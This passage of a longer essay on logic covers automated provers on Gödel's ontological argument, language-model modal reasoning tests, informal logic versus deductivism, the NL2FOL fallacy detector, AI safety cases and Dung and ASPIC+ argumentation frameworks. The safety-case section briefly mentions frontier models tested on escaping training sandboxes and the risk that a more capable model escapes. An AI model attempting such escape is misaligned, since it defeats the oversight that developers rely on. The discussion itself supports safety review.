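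Unlike first-order logic, higher-order logic has no proof method that can prove every formula valid on the standard definition of a structure. Higher-order provers use a looser definition, due to Leon Henkin, that allows more structures. Benzmüller and Scott (2025) explain in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* that anything proved on Henkin's definition also holds on the standard one.

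### A computer analysis of Gödel's argument for God

The best-known use of this method is on the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that God necessarily exists. Gödel had worked on the argument for many years when, in 1970, he showed a brief sketch of it in confidence to a fellow logician, Dana Scott. Scott mentioned a slightly modified version in a seminar, and many commentaries followed. Benzmüller and Scott report that Scott is still embarrassed about having mentioned it.

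Gödel defines God as a being that has every positive property. He says little about what "positive" means, but gives axioms for it. These are the axioms in Scott's version:

- Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Being God-like is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

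Two definitions explain the last axiom. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing necessarily exists if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something. The argument uses both necessity and quantification over properties, so first-order provers couldn't process it in its original form.

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013), in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, analyzed Scott's version with several higher-order provers. Scott's definition of an essence includes the words "that the thing has", and Gödel's manuscript does not. Without those words, the axioms contradict one another. In Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, the two researchers report that nobody had noticed this since the manuscript appeared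 in the early 1970s, until the prover LEO-II found it in 2013. Understanding LEO-II's proof took them a long time, but the contradiction can be explained in a few steps:

1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself. It necessarily implies every property, because there can be no exception.
2. Without the missing words, this empty property is an essence of everything.
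3. So if a thing necessarily exists in some world, the empty property belongs to something in every world accessible from there.
4. The first two axioms imply that every positive property possibly belongs to something. Necessary existence is positive, so some accessible world contains a thing that necessarily exists.
5. The axioms hold in that world too, so it must also access some world. By step 3, something there is different from itself, which is impossible.

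The axioms and definitions in Scott's version are consistent, because Nitpick, a program that searches for structures, found one in which they are all true. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* that the provers derived the final conclusion only with the help of intermediate theorems. The provers ran out of time when they started from the axioms alone, so people still had to supply the outline of the proof.

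The verdict also depends on what is assumed about accessibility. With no assumption, Nitpick found a counterexample to the final step. With the premise that accessibility is symmetric, the provers found a proof. Philosophers had criticized the argument for using a stronger logic, S5, which also requires every world to access itself and every world it can reach in two steps. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call this criticism "provably pointless". That goes too far, since anyone who doubted S5 because of its symmetry premise can still object.

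Finally, the provers confirmed an old objection that Scott's axioms imply "modal collapse", meaning that whatever is true is necessarily true. Under these axioms, if it rained in Leeds yesterday, it had to rain. Some critics read this as an argument against free will. Anyone who thinks some things could have been otherwise has to reject the logic or at least one axiom. The argument is valid and its premises are consistent, so it passes both the refutation test and a consistency check. People found the problem only by asking what else the premises imply. A checker can do this for any argument by testing whether the premises imply claims that the reader is sure are false.

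### Comparing readings with provers

An embedding also lets someone compare several readings of a text, each with its own logic. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller call this computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. They start from the idea that "every formalization is an interpretation". *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) describes the method, which evaluates a formula for one sentence by how well it works within the whole argument.

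An analyst might formalize the retraining argument once with the material conditional and once with Stalnaker's. A prover checks whether each version is valid, and a model finder checks whether its premises are consistent and gives a counterexample if the argument fails. The analyst then revises the formulas and runs the programs again. This process is circular, like reflective equilibrium, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider the circle virtuous.

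Formalizing an argument is best for showing what each reading assumes or implies, such as a premise about accessibility or a modal collapse. It is less safe as a way to choose a reading, because a translator can make an argument valid by picking a convenient logic, just as they can by picking convenient predicates. A report should therefore name the logic as well as the premises, so that readers can dispute a claim such as "the conclusion follows if accessibility is symmetric."

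### Do language models follow the stated logic?

A language model can judge an argument directly when a solver can't handle one of its claims, but its judgment may be unreliable. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested models on sentences such as "If Ann has a queen, then Bob has a jack" and "Bob must have a king" in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. All the models made some basic mistakes, though fewer when they reasoned step by step. Even the best models gave contradictory answers across related inferences.

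*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) is a newer test of whether models can apply the logic they are given. It pairs problems that have the same premises and conclusion but different rules. In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding. The conclusion is that from every accessible world, some world is accessible where both are true. This follows if accessibility is symmetric, since one can always return to the starting world, but not if accessibility is only reflexive and transitive. Provers established the right answers, and a model scored only if it got both problems in a pair right.

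The main set has 160 pairs. A strategy that looks at the rule and ignores the formula would score 50%.

| Model | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning mode | 88.1% |

The first five rows are for models that had to answer yes or no immediately. Models often gave the same answer to both problems in a pair even though the rule had changed, so they got one of them wrong. Claude Sonnet 5's score is also low partly because it left many replies blank. When both of its replies were readable, it got 89.7% of pairs right. DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better on the same prompts with reasoning mode on, so its low score without reasoning doesn't mean that it can't apply the rules. The test used artificial English and one response per problem,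 and only DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted the whole main set in reasoning mode.

Writing the problems in formal notation was not a reliable fix. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the accessibility rule, 6% when it spelled the rule out, and 44% when everything was written in a formal language.

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) lists words like "must" and "may" among the central difficulties of translating text into first-order logic, along with scope, negation and background knowledge. When Andrieu and Sileo left out the accessibility rules, the models' answers often matched a familiar logic, though not always the same one. One such logic is T, in which whatever is necessary is true. If a model translates "ought" as necessity and assumes T, the argument "The firm ought to return the deposit, so it will" becomes valid. A translator should therefore write the accessibility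 rules into the formulas as premises, so that a person can read them and object.

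## Is deductive validity the right standard for everyday arguments?

Modal and higher-order logics let a translator get closer to what people mean, but an argument still passes only if it is valid. Many philosophers think this is the wrong test for most everyday arguments. Their case comes down to this:

1. If validity is the right standard for everyday arguments, then every good argument is valid and every valid argument is good.
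2. Some good arguments are invalid.
3. Some valid arguments are bad.
4. So validity is not the right standard.

This argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The third premise is hard to deny, because "R7 is safe, therefore R7 is safe" is valid but useless. Deductivists, who defend validity as the standard, accept the third premise and weaken the first, saying that a good argument has to be valid but also needs premises worth believing. The main dispute is about the second premise.

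Three kinds of argument seem to support it:

- **Expert testimony:** A cardiologist who has studied the scan says that the valve is leaking, so it is leaking.
- **Induction:** Traffic fell in all 40 cities that expanded their bus networks last year, so it will fall in Leeds.
- **Weighing pros and cons:** The flat is cheap and close to work, though the street is noisy, so we should take it.

Cardiologists make mistakes, Leeds may be unusual, and a cheap flat close to work may still be a bad choice, so a solver would find a counterexample to each argument. Yet people reason this way every day and are often right to. Courts, for example, convict on evidence that proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt but does not make it certain.

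New information can also strengthen or weaken these arguments. The case for the flat gets stronger if the landlord includes the heating and may fail if there is damp in the bedroom. A valid argument, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises you add, because any structure that makes all the premises true also makes the original ones true. The philosopher Carl Wellman called arguments of this third kind conductive, and Trudy Govier later defended them as a distinct type.

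### Toulmin and the informal logicians

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained that logicians had modeled all reasoning on mathematics when a court of law would have been a better model. He divided an argument into six parts and illustrated them with an example about nationality.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject |
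| Warrant (permits the step from data to claim) | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject |
| Backing (supports the warrant) | The relevant statutes |
| Qualifier | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalized American |

A translation into first-order logic would turn the data and the warrant into premises and leave out "presumably" and "unless". Toulmin also held that backing varies by field. A lawyer cites statutes and a biologist cites a classification of species, so he thought no single standard could determine how much backing is enough.

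At a 1967 symposium on logic and natural language, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized his own profession and challenged anyone present to name a serious argument in ordinary language whose validity had been successfully evaluated using formal logic. Amazon's checker arguably meets the challenge, but only for questions about a written policy.

In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed replacing validity with three criteria. The premises should be acceptable to a reasonable audience, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Govier's textbook uses a similar test. Under these criteria, premises can be sufficient because the argument is valid, but also because of a good track record or a balance of reasons.

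This test gives sensible results for all three arguments above and rules out circular ones, because nobody who doubts the conclusion would find the premise acceptable. Its weakness is that it doesn't define how much support is sufficient. Two careful readers can apply the three conditions to the same text and disagree, while a solver's answer doesn't depend on who runs it.

### What follows and what to believe

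The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic does not tell people what to infer. It describes which statements follow from which, whereas reasoning changes what a person believes, and that can mean giving up a belief as well as adding one.

Suppose a reader believes that traffic falls in every city that expands its bus network, and that Leeds has expanded its network. It follows that traffic will fall in Leeds, but she then sees reliable counts showing that it rose. The three beliefs can't all be true, and logic alone does not determine which one to drop. She might give up the general claim, or check whether Leeds really expanded its network. The sensible choice depends on how good her evidence is for each belief.

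Harman also pointed out that nobody should believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because that would fill their mind with useless consequences. For example, "Leeds has expanded its network" implies "Leeds has expanded its network or the moon is made of cheese", and any other sentence could replace the part after "or".

Harman's point limits what a reader can conclude from a solver's verdict, whether or not deductive validity is the right standard for everyday arguments. A proof shows that she cannot consistently accept the premises and deny the conclusion. If the conclusion is hard to believe, the proof may give her good reason to doubt a premise.

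### Rebuilding every argument as valid

Deductivists reply that the good arguments only look invalid because they leave a premise unstated. Leo Groarke, who defended deductivism against Govier in 1992, holds that people should interpret ordinary arguments as attempts at valid ones. If the premises are plausible but not certain, the conclusion is plausible too. In the argument about the cardiologist, the missing premise is that she is right about this scan. Once that premise is added, the doubt about whether the conclusion follows becomes doubt about whether the premise is true.

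A crude version of this approach fills the gap with something false. "Whatever a cardiologist says about a scan is true" makes the argument valid, but nobody should accept it. The philosopher of science Alan Musgrave found a better way to treat inferences to the best explanation. Applied to the faulty argument about Leeds, it gives:

1. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact.
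2. Car traffic is falling in Leeds.
3. The best available explanation is that Leeds has expanded its bus network.
4. So it is reasonable to believe that Leeds has expanded its bus network.

This version is valid, and its first premise can still be true when the resulting belief is wrong, because a reasonable belief can be false. If a reader learns that a large employer in Leeds has closed, the third premise fails, but the argument is still valid. However, the conclusion is weaker because it is about what it is reasonable to believe, and no longer directly about buses.

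Critics object that validity can't separate good arguments from bad ones, because adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. Deductivists reply that requiring validity has a different purpose, which is to make whoever reconstructs the argument write down its weak point so that other people can judge it.

That reply is good when a reader can check the added premise separately. For example, a reader can test "The best available explanation is that Leeds has expanded its network" by thinking of rival explanations. If the added premise is only a conditional linking the stated premises to the conclusion, the reader still has to judge whether the stated premises are enough for the conclusion, which Johnson and Blair call sufficiency, and that judgment is no easier than before.

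The argument about the flat is harder for deductivists. The premise "Anyone should take a flat that is cheap, close to work and on a noisy street" is false, since such a flat may be damp. Deductivists can add the premise that nothing else counts strongly enough against this flat. That premise is plausible only because somebody looked for other drawbacks and found none, and "there are none" does not follow deductively from "we found none". Making that step valid takes a further premise about how thorough the search was. At some point people have to accept a premise on evidence that does not guarantee it. Deductivists can agree, since they require valid steps but not certain premises.

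In some arguments, the doubt does not seem to come from any premise. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn in which 90 of the 100 balls are red, and concludes that the ball is red. They may be certain of both premises but not of the conclusion. To make the argument valid, a deductivist has to change the conclusion to "the ball is probably red", which follows given the rules of probability.

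Deductivism is most useful for finding out what an argument depends on. It doesn't settle whether the argument is good, because the reader still has to judge the premises.

### Questions to ask about an expert

Argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, take a different approach to the same gap. The best-known collection is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. In its scheme for expert opinion, if E is an expert in a subject that includes the claim A, and E asserts A, then A may be taken as true. A council report uses this scheme if it argues that a footbridge is safe because an engineer said so. The conclusion is provisional, and the scheme comes with questions whose answers could undermine it.

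| Critical question | For the footbridge |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | Is she a qualified engineer with a good record? |
| Is E an expert in the right field? | Does she work on bridges, or on drainage? |
| What did E say that implies A? | Did she say "safe", or "safe for 20 people at a time"? |
| Is E personally reliable? | Is the firm that built the bridge paying her? |
| Do other experts agree? | Did last year's inspector reach the same conclusion? |
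| Does E have evidence? | Did she inspect the bridge, or only the drawings? |

An attack on a person is not always a fallacy. "Ignore her, she's paid by the builder" has the same form as "Ignore her, she's from Leeds", but only the first bears on whether to trust her word. Walton treated many traditional fallacies as misuses of argument patterns that are reasonable in other cases. For example, "There's smoke, so presumably there's a fire" is usually a good inference, even though it has the form of affirming the consequent.

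Argumentation schemes and deductivism are more similar than they seem. A textbook by Groarke, Christopher Tindale and J. Frederick Little presents expert testimony without critical questions and includes more of the key assumptions as premises. Each question then becomes a claim that the argument needs, such as "the engineer inspected the bridge". A practical advantage of using questions is that the list need not be treated as complete.

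Asking questions also suits language models, because a pointless question wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time, while a wrong verdict can mislead them. In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Blanca Calvo Figueras and Rodrigo Agerri compared questions made from Walton's templates with questions written by language models. They concluded that the models were reasonable at the task but had much room for improvement. Engineers have tried something similar on safety arguments. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), one earlier framework used reasoning schemes and questions to review these arguments, and newer approaches use language models to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. The paper describes the newer approaches as promising but says they cover a limited range of defeaters and still rely on human judgment.

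### Finding fallacies by testing validity

NL2FOL, the system that Lalwani and colleagues tested on the man who loved cheese, is an experiment in using validity as the standard. It calls an argument a fallacy if a solver finds that it is invalid. Lalwani and colleagues published it at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in December 2025. The system makes a separate call to a language model for most steps of the translation:

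1. It splits the text into a claim and what the author infers from it.
2. It lists the things the text mentions and works out how they are related, for example that men are people.
3. It lists their properties, such as being tall or liking cheese.
4. It checks each pair of properties to see whether one implies the other, and adds any implication it finds as background knowledge.
5. It combines all this into one formula, and a solver tests whether that formula is valid.

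The fourth step supplies unstated premises, so it determines many of the verdicts. One of the paper's examples of a good argument is that a boy is jumping on a skateboard, so he is doing a skateboarding trick. The system adds the premise that everyone who jumps on the skateboard does the trick, which makes the argument valid. For the argument about the man who loved cheese, it adds only that loving and liking imply each other, which doesn't make the argument valid. That argument would also have been valid if the system had added that all tall people like whatever any one of them likes.

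Lalwani and colleagues took their fallacies from two collections. LOGIC has 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, and LOGICCLIMATE has 1,079 from news articles about climate change. The good arguments came from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Lalwani and colleagues used only the entailment pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first. Each test had equal numbers of fallacies and good arguments. The table gives F1 scores for finding fallacies when the model answered directly and when it translated the arguments for NL2FOL.

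| Model | LOGIC, direct | LOGIC, NL2FOL | LOGICCLIMATE, direct | LOGICCLIMATE, NL2FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 71% | 47% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 75% | 60% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 58% | 80% |
| o1-preview | 93% | – | 67% | – |

A program that called everything a fallacy would score 67%. On the quiz examples, the stronger models did much better without the solver, perhaps because they had seen the examples and their labels during training, as Lalwani and colleagues suggest. On the climate examples, every model that could run NL2FOL did better with it. GPT-4o found 80% of the climate fallacies with NL2FOL and 42% when answering directly. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gap may differ for current ones.

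When GPT-4o replaced the solver as judge of the finished formulas, accuracy on the climate set fell from 80% to 73%. Most mistakes came before the solver step. Experts in logic traced 100 wrong answers to their causes and attributed 54 to missing or wrong background knowledge. For example, the system called "Two dogs are fighting in a field. Consequently, the two dogs are outside" a fallacy because it had failed to add that anything in a field is outside. It made the opposite mistake with "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet", which Lalwani and colleagues read as a conclusion with no premise. The translation put roughly the same statement on both sides of the implication, so the solver reported a valid argument.

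A better translator would not fix the larger problem, that an argument can be invalid without being fallacious. The paper's table of examples includes the fallacy "Everyone should like coffee: 95% of teachers do!" The argument "95% of a random sample of voters support the bill, so most voters do" is also invalid, but opinion polls rely on this kind of reasoning. NL2FOL would either call it a fallacy or add a premise that makes it valid, depending on its background step rather than on whether the sample was random. This problem could not show up in the experiment, because every good argument in it was an entailment, and none was of the kind that Toulmin and Govier had in mind.

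Some fallacies are also deductively valid. LOGIC includes circular claims among its 13 categories, and a faithful translation of a circular argument passes the refutation test. NL2FOL can correctly label such an argument a fallacy only by mistranslating it, for instance by using two unrelated predicates for the same idea.

### Do safety cases need valid arguments?

The dispute has practical consequences for safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators and companies in safety-critical industries have used them for decades. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement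 learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behavior.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) among the processes it had introduced.

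OpenAI describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured and based on evidence, but this description does not require them to be deductively valid. Engineers have argued for years about whether they should be.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 20 papers that proposed formalizing safety arguments or similar ones. None offered substantial evidence that formalization helped, or even that it would solve a common problem. An earlier review of three real safety arguments had found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, most commonly using the wrong reasons (16 cases) and ambiguous language (ten). None of the kinds was strictly formal, so a proof checker might not have found any of the 45 fallacies.

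Graydon uses a short logic program to show what such a checker misses. Given that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, the program proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. It cannot detect that the symbol for "bank" has two meanings. An engineer could also write a rule that software meets its deadlines if it has passed its unit tests and somebody has reviewed the code. A checker would accept any proof that used this rule, though neither fact shows that the software is fast enough.

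Graydon also doubts that making the steps valid would help much. The premises of most safety arguments are that engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, and the conclusion is that they dealt with all hazards. Replacing the first premise with "engineers identified every hazard" makes the argument valid, but Graydon says that this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Formal notation is also a problem because managers and mechanical engineers need to understand a safety case, and many of them can't read logic.

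Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, take the opposite view of valid steps. They explicitly adopt Groarke's kind of deductivism and want every step to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", because then doubts "have nowhere to hide". They agree that making a step valid moves the doubt into the premises, and they consider this the main benefit. Suppose a team argues that its testing was sound because it used a sound way of judging the results, followed a sound procedure and tested the right software. To make the step valid, the team must add that nothing else could have made the testing unsound. This side condition needs its own evidence, which the team would gather much as it would search for hazards. If a team can't yet make a step valid, the software could insert the premise "something missing here". This premise does the same job as the connecting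 conditional, but it is labelled to warn the reader.

The same discipline can expose loose wording in the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case that rests on a system having "passed N tests", which almost any system will eventually do if nobody counts the failures in between. The claim should be that the system handled N demands in a row without failing, and that no other failures occurred.

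Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate requiring valid steps from using symbolic notation, as Graydon does. Bloomfield and Rushby want valid steps, but they write their cases in ordinary English, so a manager can read them. Their approach is also open to the Desert Bank error, since a step can look valid in English when a word has changed its meaning. The objection about notation applies more to work such as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses a logic engine to analyze the content of Assurance 2.0 cases.

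The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. Graydon proposed experiments to compare how long volunteers take, and which errors they miss, when they review the same argument with and without formal tools. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers and managers, which is weaker evidence than such experiments would provide. But human review is not reliable by itself. In the earlier review of real safety arguments, each of the two reviewers missed fallacies that the other found.

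Even without those experiments, frontier AI training gives a fairly strong reason to prefer valid steps. OpenAI says it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, the isolated environments where it trains new models. Suppose a safety case argues that the model now in training will not escape because every attempt failed. An engineer used to judging by track record might accept this. To make the step valid, the writer has to add that the new model will not become better at escaping than the models that tried. That is hard to support, because the training is meant to produce a more capable model. OpenAI cites a similar problem, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", to explain why its safety cases can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

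Writing that premise down also lets critics challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a countercase, in which a different team argues that the system is unsafe. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes a similar requirement in OpenAI's guidelines. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

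## How do argumentation frameworks handle exceptions and objections?

A dissent report is useful only if an objection can overturn a conclusion. In first-order logic, adding a premise never overturns a conclusion, a property called monotonicity.

*Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) gives the example of Tux, who is a bird and can therefore fly. This inference is defeasible, so it fails once we learn that Tux is a penguin. If a translator writes "birds fly" as ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), a solver proves that Tux flies. Adding that Tux is a penguin and that no penguin flies leaves this proof valid and adds a proof that Tux does not fly. Anything then follows from the contradiction.

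The translator could write the exception into the rule: ∀x ((Bird(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x)) → Flies(x)). The contradiction disappears, but the solver can no longer conclude that Tux flies until someone states that he isn't a penguin. Ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings are exceptions too, so the translator would have to rule out every exception before the solver could draw an ordinary conclusion.

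In a non-monotonic logic, a new premise can remove a conclusion. Argumentation frameworks achieve this in two stages, first building arguments and then selecting the acceptable ones. Caminada and Amgoud (2007) point out in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* that the building stage is monotonic. New information never deletes an argument, but it can add arguments that conflict with existing ones, so conclusions disappear only at the selection stage.

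### Dung's definitions

The standard account of selection comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments, and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The definition ignores the content of the arguments, so a program selects the acceptable ones from the pattern of attacks alone. It needs five definitions:

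- A set S of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S **defends** an argument if, for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker.
- The **characteristic function** F turns a set S into the set F(S) of all arguments that S defends.
- S is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

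When there are finitely many arguments, the program finds the grounded extension by starting with the empty set and applying F until the result stops changing. Take the dispute about buses in Leeds:

- **A:** Leeds has expanded its bus network, so car traffic will fall there.
- **B:** Leeds is widening its ring road, which will draw more cars, so traffic will not fall.
- **C:** The council has cancelled the road scheme, so the ring road is not getting any wider.

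C attacks B, and B attacks A.

| Step | S | F(S) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | {C} | Nothing attacks C, and the empty set cannot defend A or B |
| 2 | {C} | {A, C} | C attacks B, the only argument that attacks A |
| 3 | {A, C} | {A, C} | Nothing changes, so the program stops |

The grounded extension is {A, C}, so a reader can accept the forecast. Suppose a newly elected council then reinstates the scheme, which adds an argument D that attacks C. The program starts again from the empty set, which defends only D. {D} also defends B, because D attacks C, and {B, D} defends nothing else, so it is the new grounded extension. Dung summarizes the principle with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The forecast is no longer accepted, although nobody withdrew or changed it.

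### When two arguments attack each other

A well-known puzzle concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. One argument is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other.

The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends neither argument. Therefore F(∅) = ∅, and the grounded extension is empty. But the set containing only the Republican argument is admissible because that argument attacks its attacker, and the same is true of the Quaker argument. Dung calls an admissible set a preferred extension if no larger admissible set contains it. This framework has two preferred extensions, one for each view of Nixon.

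A rule for selecting such sets is called a semantics. These three are among the best known:

| Semantics | What it selects | Number of extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The smallest set S with F(S) = S | Always one, which may be empty |
| Preferred | Every admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | At least one |
| Stable | Every conflict-free set that attacks all the arguments outside it | Possibly none |

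The stable semantics can fail to give an answer. If a framework's only argument attacks itself, the only conflict-free set is the empty set, which isn't stable because it doesn't attack that argument. A checker that uses the stable semantics therefore needs a way to report that there is no answer.

Someone using the preferred semantics must also decide which arguments to accept when there are several extensions. A credulous reader accepts any argument that appears in at least one extension, and a skeptical reader accepts only those that appear in all of them. In the Nixon example, the skeptical reader accepts neither argument, which matches the grounded answer, though the two can differ in other cases.

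Suppose one inspector reports that a footbridge is closed because its deck is cracked, and that it has no other damage. Another reports that it is closed because a pillar is cracked, and that it has no other damage. The two reports attack each other. Both also attack the argument that we can use the bridge because it is normally open, and that argument attacks the argument that we should go round by the road.

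There are two preferred extensions, each containing one report and the argument for going round. A skeptical reader accepts only the arguments in both, and so goes round. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker. Going round is the better answer if both inspectors found damage and disagree only about where, but accepting nothing is better if the contradiction suggests that neither looked. The framework doesn't contain that information, so choosing between the two semantics means choosing how cautious to be.

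### Opening up the arguments with ASPIC+

Dung's definitions don't help anyone decide what counts as an argument or an attack. ASPIC+, which Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, revise and extend, supplies this missing part. It builds arguments by chaining together two kinds of rules:

- A strict rule, written a → b, means that anyone who accepts a must accept b, no matter what.
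- A defeasible rule, written a ⇒ b, means that anyone who accepts a must accept b unless there is a good reason not to.

These arrows stand for inference rules, which a program applies only from left to right. The arrow in a first-order formula also allows inferring "not a" from "not b".

Premises are also either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can. The footbridge argument from the previous section, "The engineer says that it is safe, so it is safe", uses an ordinary premise and a defeasible rule, which leaves it open to three kinds of attack.

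| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | She never said that it was safe |
| Rebutting | The conclusion of a defeasible rule | Last year's inspector found it unsafe, so it is unsafe |
| Undercutting | The step from premise to conclusion | The firm that built the bridge is paying her, so her word doesn't settle the matter |

An undercutting argument blocks this reason for thinking that the bridge is safe, without giving a reason to think that it is unsafe. Critical questions about an expert often point to such attacks. Modgil and Prakken note that defeasible rules can express argumentation schemes.

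The conclusion of a strict rule can't be attacked directly. The rule's premises guarantee its conclusion, so someone who rejects the conclusion has to attack something it depends on.

Some arguments are stronger than others, so ASPIC+ separates attacks from defeats. An undermining or rebutting attack normally becomes a defeat unless the attacking argument is strictly weaker than its target. For example, the argument that Tweety does not fly because she is a penguin is stronger than the argument that she flies because she is a bird, since penguins are a special kind of bird. Undercutting attacks always become defeats. A program then applies Dung's definitions to the defeats and computes the grounded extension as before.

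### The passenger denied boarding

An and colleagues tested Amazon's checker, ARc, on a refund policy that illustrates what this adds. A customer says his flight operated but he did not travel because the airline denied him boarding. He asks whether he can have a refund, and the chatbot says yes.

The answer is correct. The policy begins with a general statement that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund, and a later section lists special circumstances in which they may be. But before anyone had vetted the rule model, it contained these two rules:

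- **No-travel rule:** If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- **Denied-boarding rule:** If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

ARc treats both rules as formulas without exceptions, so under them no passenger could be in this customer's situation, and it returned the verdict Impossible. An and colleagues say that this happened repeatedly because the translation step often misses exceptions stated elsewhere in a document. The verdict was still helpful because it came with the two conflicting rules, which people could then repair.

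The obvious repair in classical logic is to add "and the airline did not deny boarding" to the no-travel rule. This removes the contradiction but changes the verdict in an ordinary case. Suppose another customer says only that her flight operated and she did not travel, and the chatbot answers that she cannot have a refund. The solver finds a counterexample in which the airline denied her boarding, so the verdict is Satisfiable.

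In ASPIC+, both rules become defeasible, and the three facts about the first customer are axioms. The rules give one argument for a refund and one against, and each rebuts the other. If neither rule has priority, the grounded extension contains only the three facts. If the denied-boarding rule has priority, the argument for a refund defeats the argument against it, but not the reverse, so the grounded extension also contains the refund.

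For the second customer, the program can build only the argument against a refund, so it accepts that conclusion. If she later adds that the airline denied her boarding, the program changes its conclusion. A clerk handling routine claims needs the default answer, but ARc's Satisfiable verdict may be more useful to a chatbot's customer, because the counterexample shows an exception she should ask about.

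A translator could replace the priority with an undercutting attack, stating that the no-travel rule does not apply to passengers denied boarding. By itself, this leaves the refund undecided. That may be closer to the text, which says only that such passengers may qualify, whereas the translated rule makes them eligible in every case.

Legal programmers already use this pattern. Catala, a programming language for statutes, uses defeasible reasoning to represent general cases and their exceptions (An et al.).

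### Comparing arguments that have several steps

A priority between two rules does not settle which argument is stronger when an argument uses more than one rule. Suppose the airline has no record of the incident, so we need a third defeasible rule, the testimony rule: if a passenger says that the airline denied him boarding, it did. Suppose also that this rule is weaker than the no-travel rule, which is weaker than the denied-boarding rule.

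Caminada describes two principles for comparing the arguments. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rule in each. The refund argument wins under this principle because it ends with the denied-boarding rule. Under the weakest-link principle, which compares all the defeasible rules, it loses because its testimony rule is weaker than anything in its rival.

Neither result is clearly wrong. The last-link principle suits a dispute about which contract clause takes precedence, but it ignores how poor the evidence is. The weakest-link principle takes the evidence into account, but only by ranking a claim about honesty against a contract clause, and it is unclear what that ranking means.

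### Conclusions that cannot be true together

A more basic difficulty is that a carelessly built system can accept statements that contradict one another. Caminada and Amgoud demonstrated this with an example about a man called John, who wears something that looks like a wedding ring and often stays out late with his friends. The system has four rules:

- Someone who wears such a ring is usually married (defeasible).
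- Someone who often stays out late with friends is usually a bachelor (defeasible).
- Someone who is married has a wife (strict).
- Someone who is a bachelor does not have a wife (strict).

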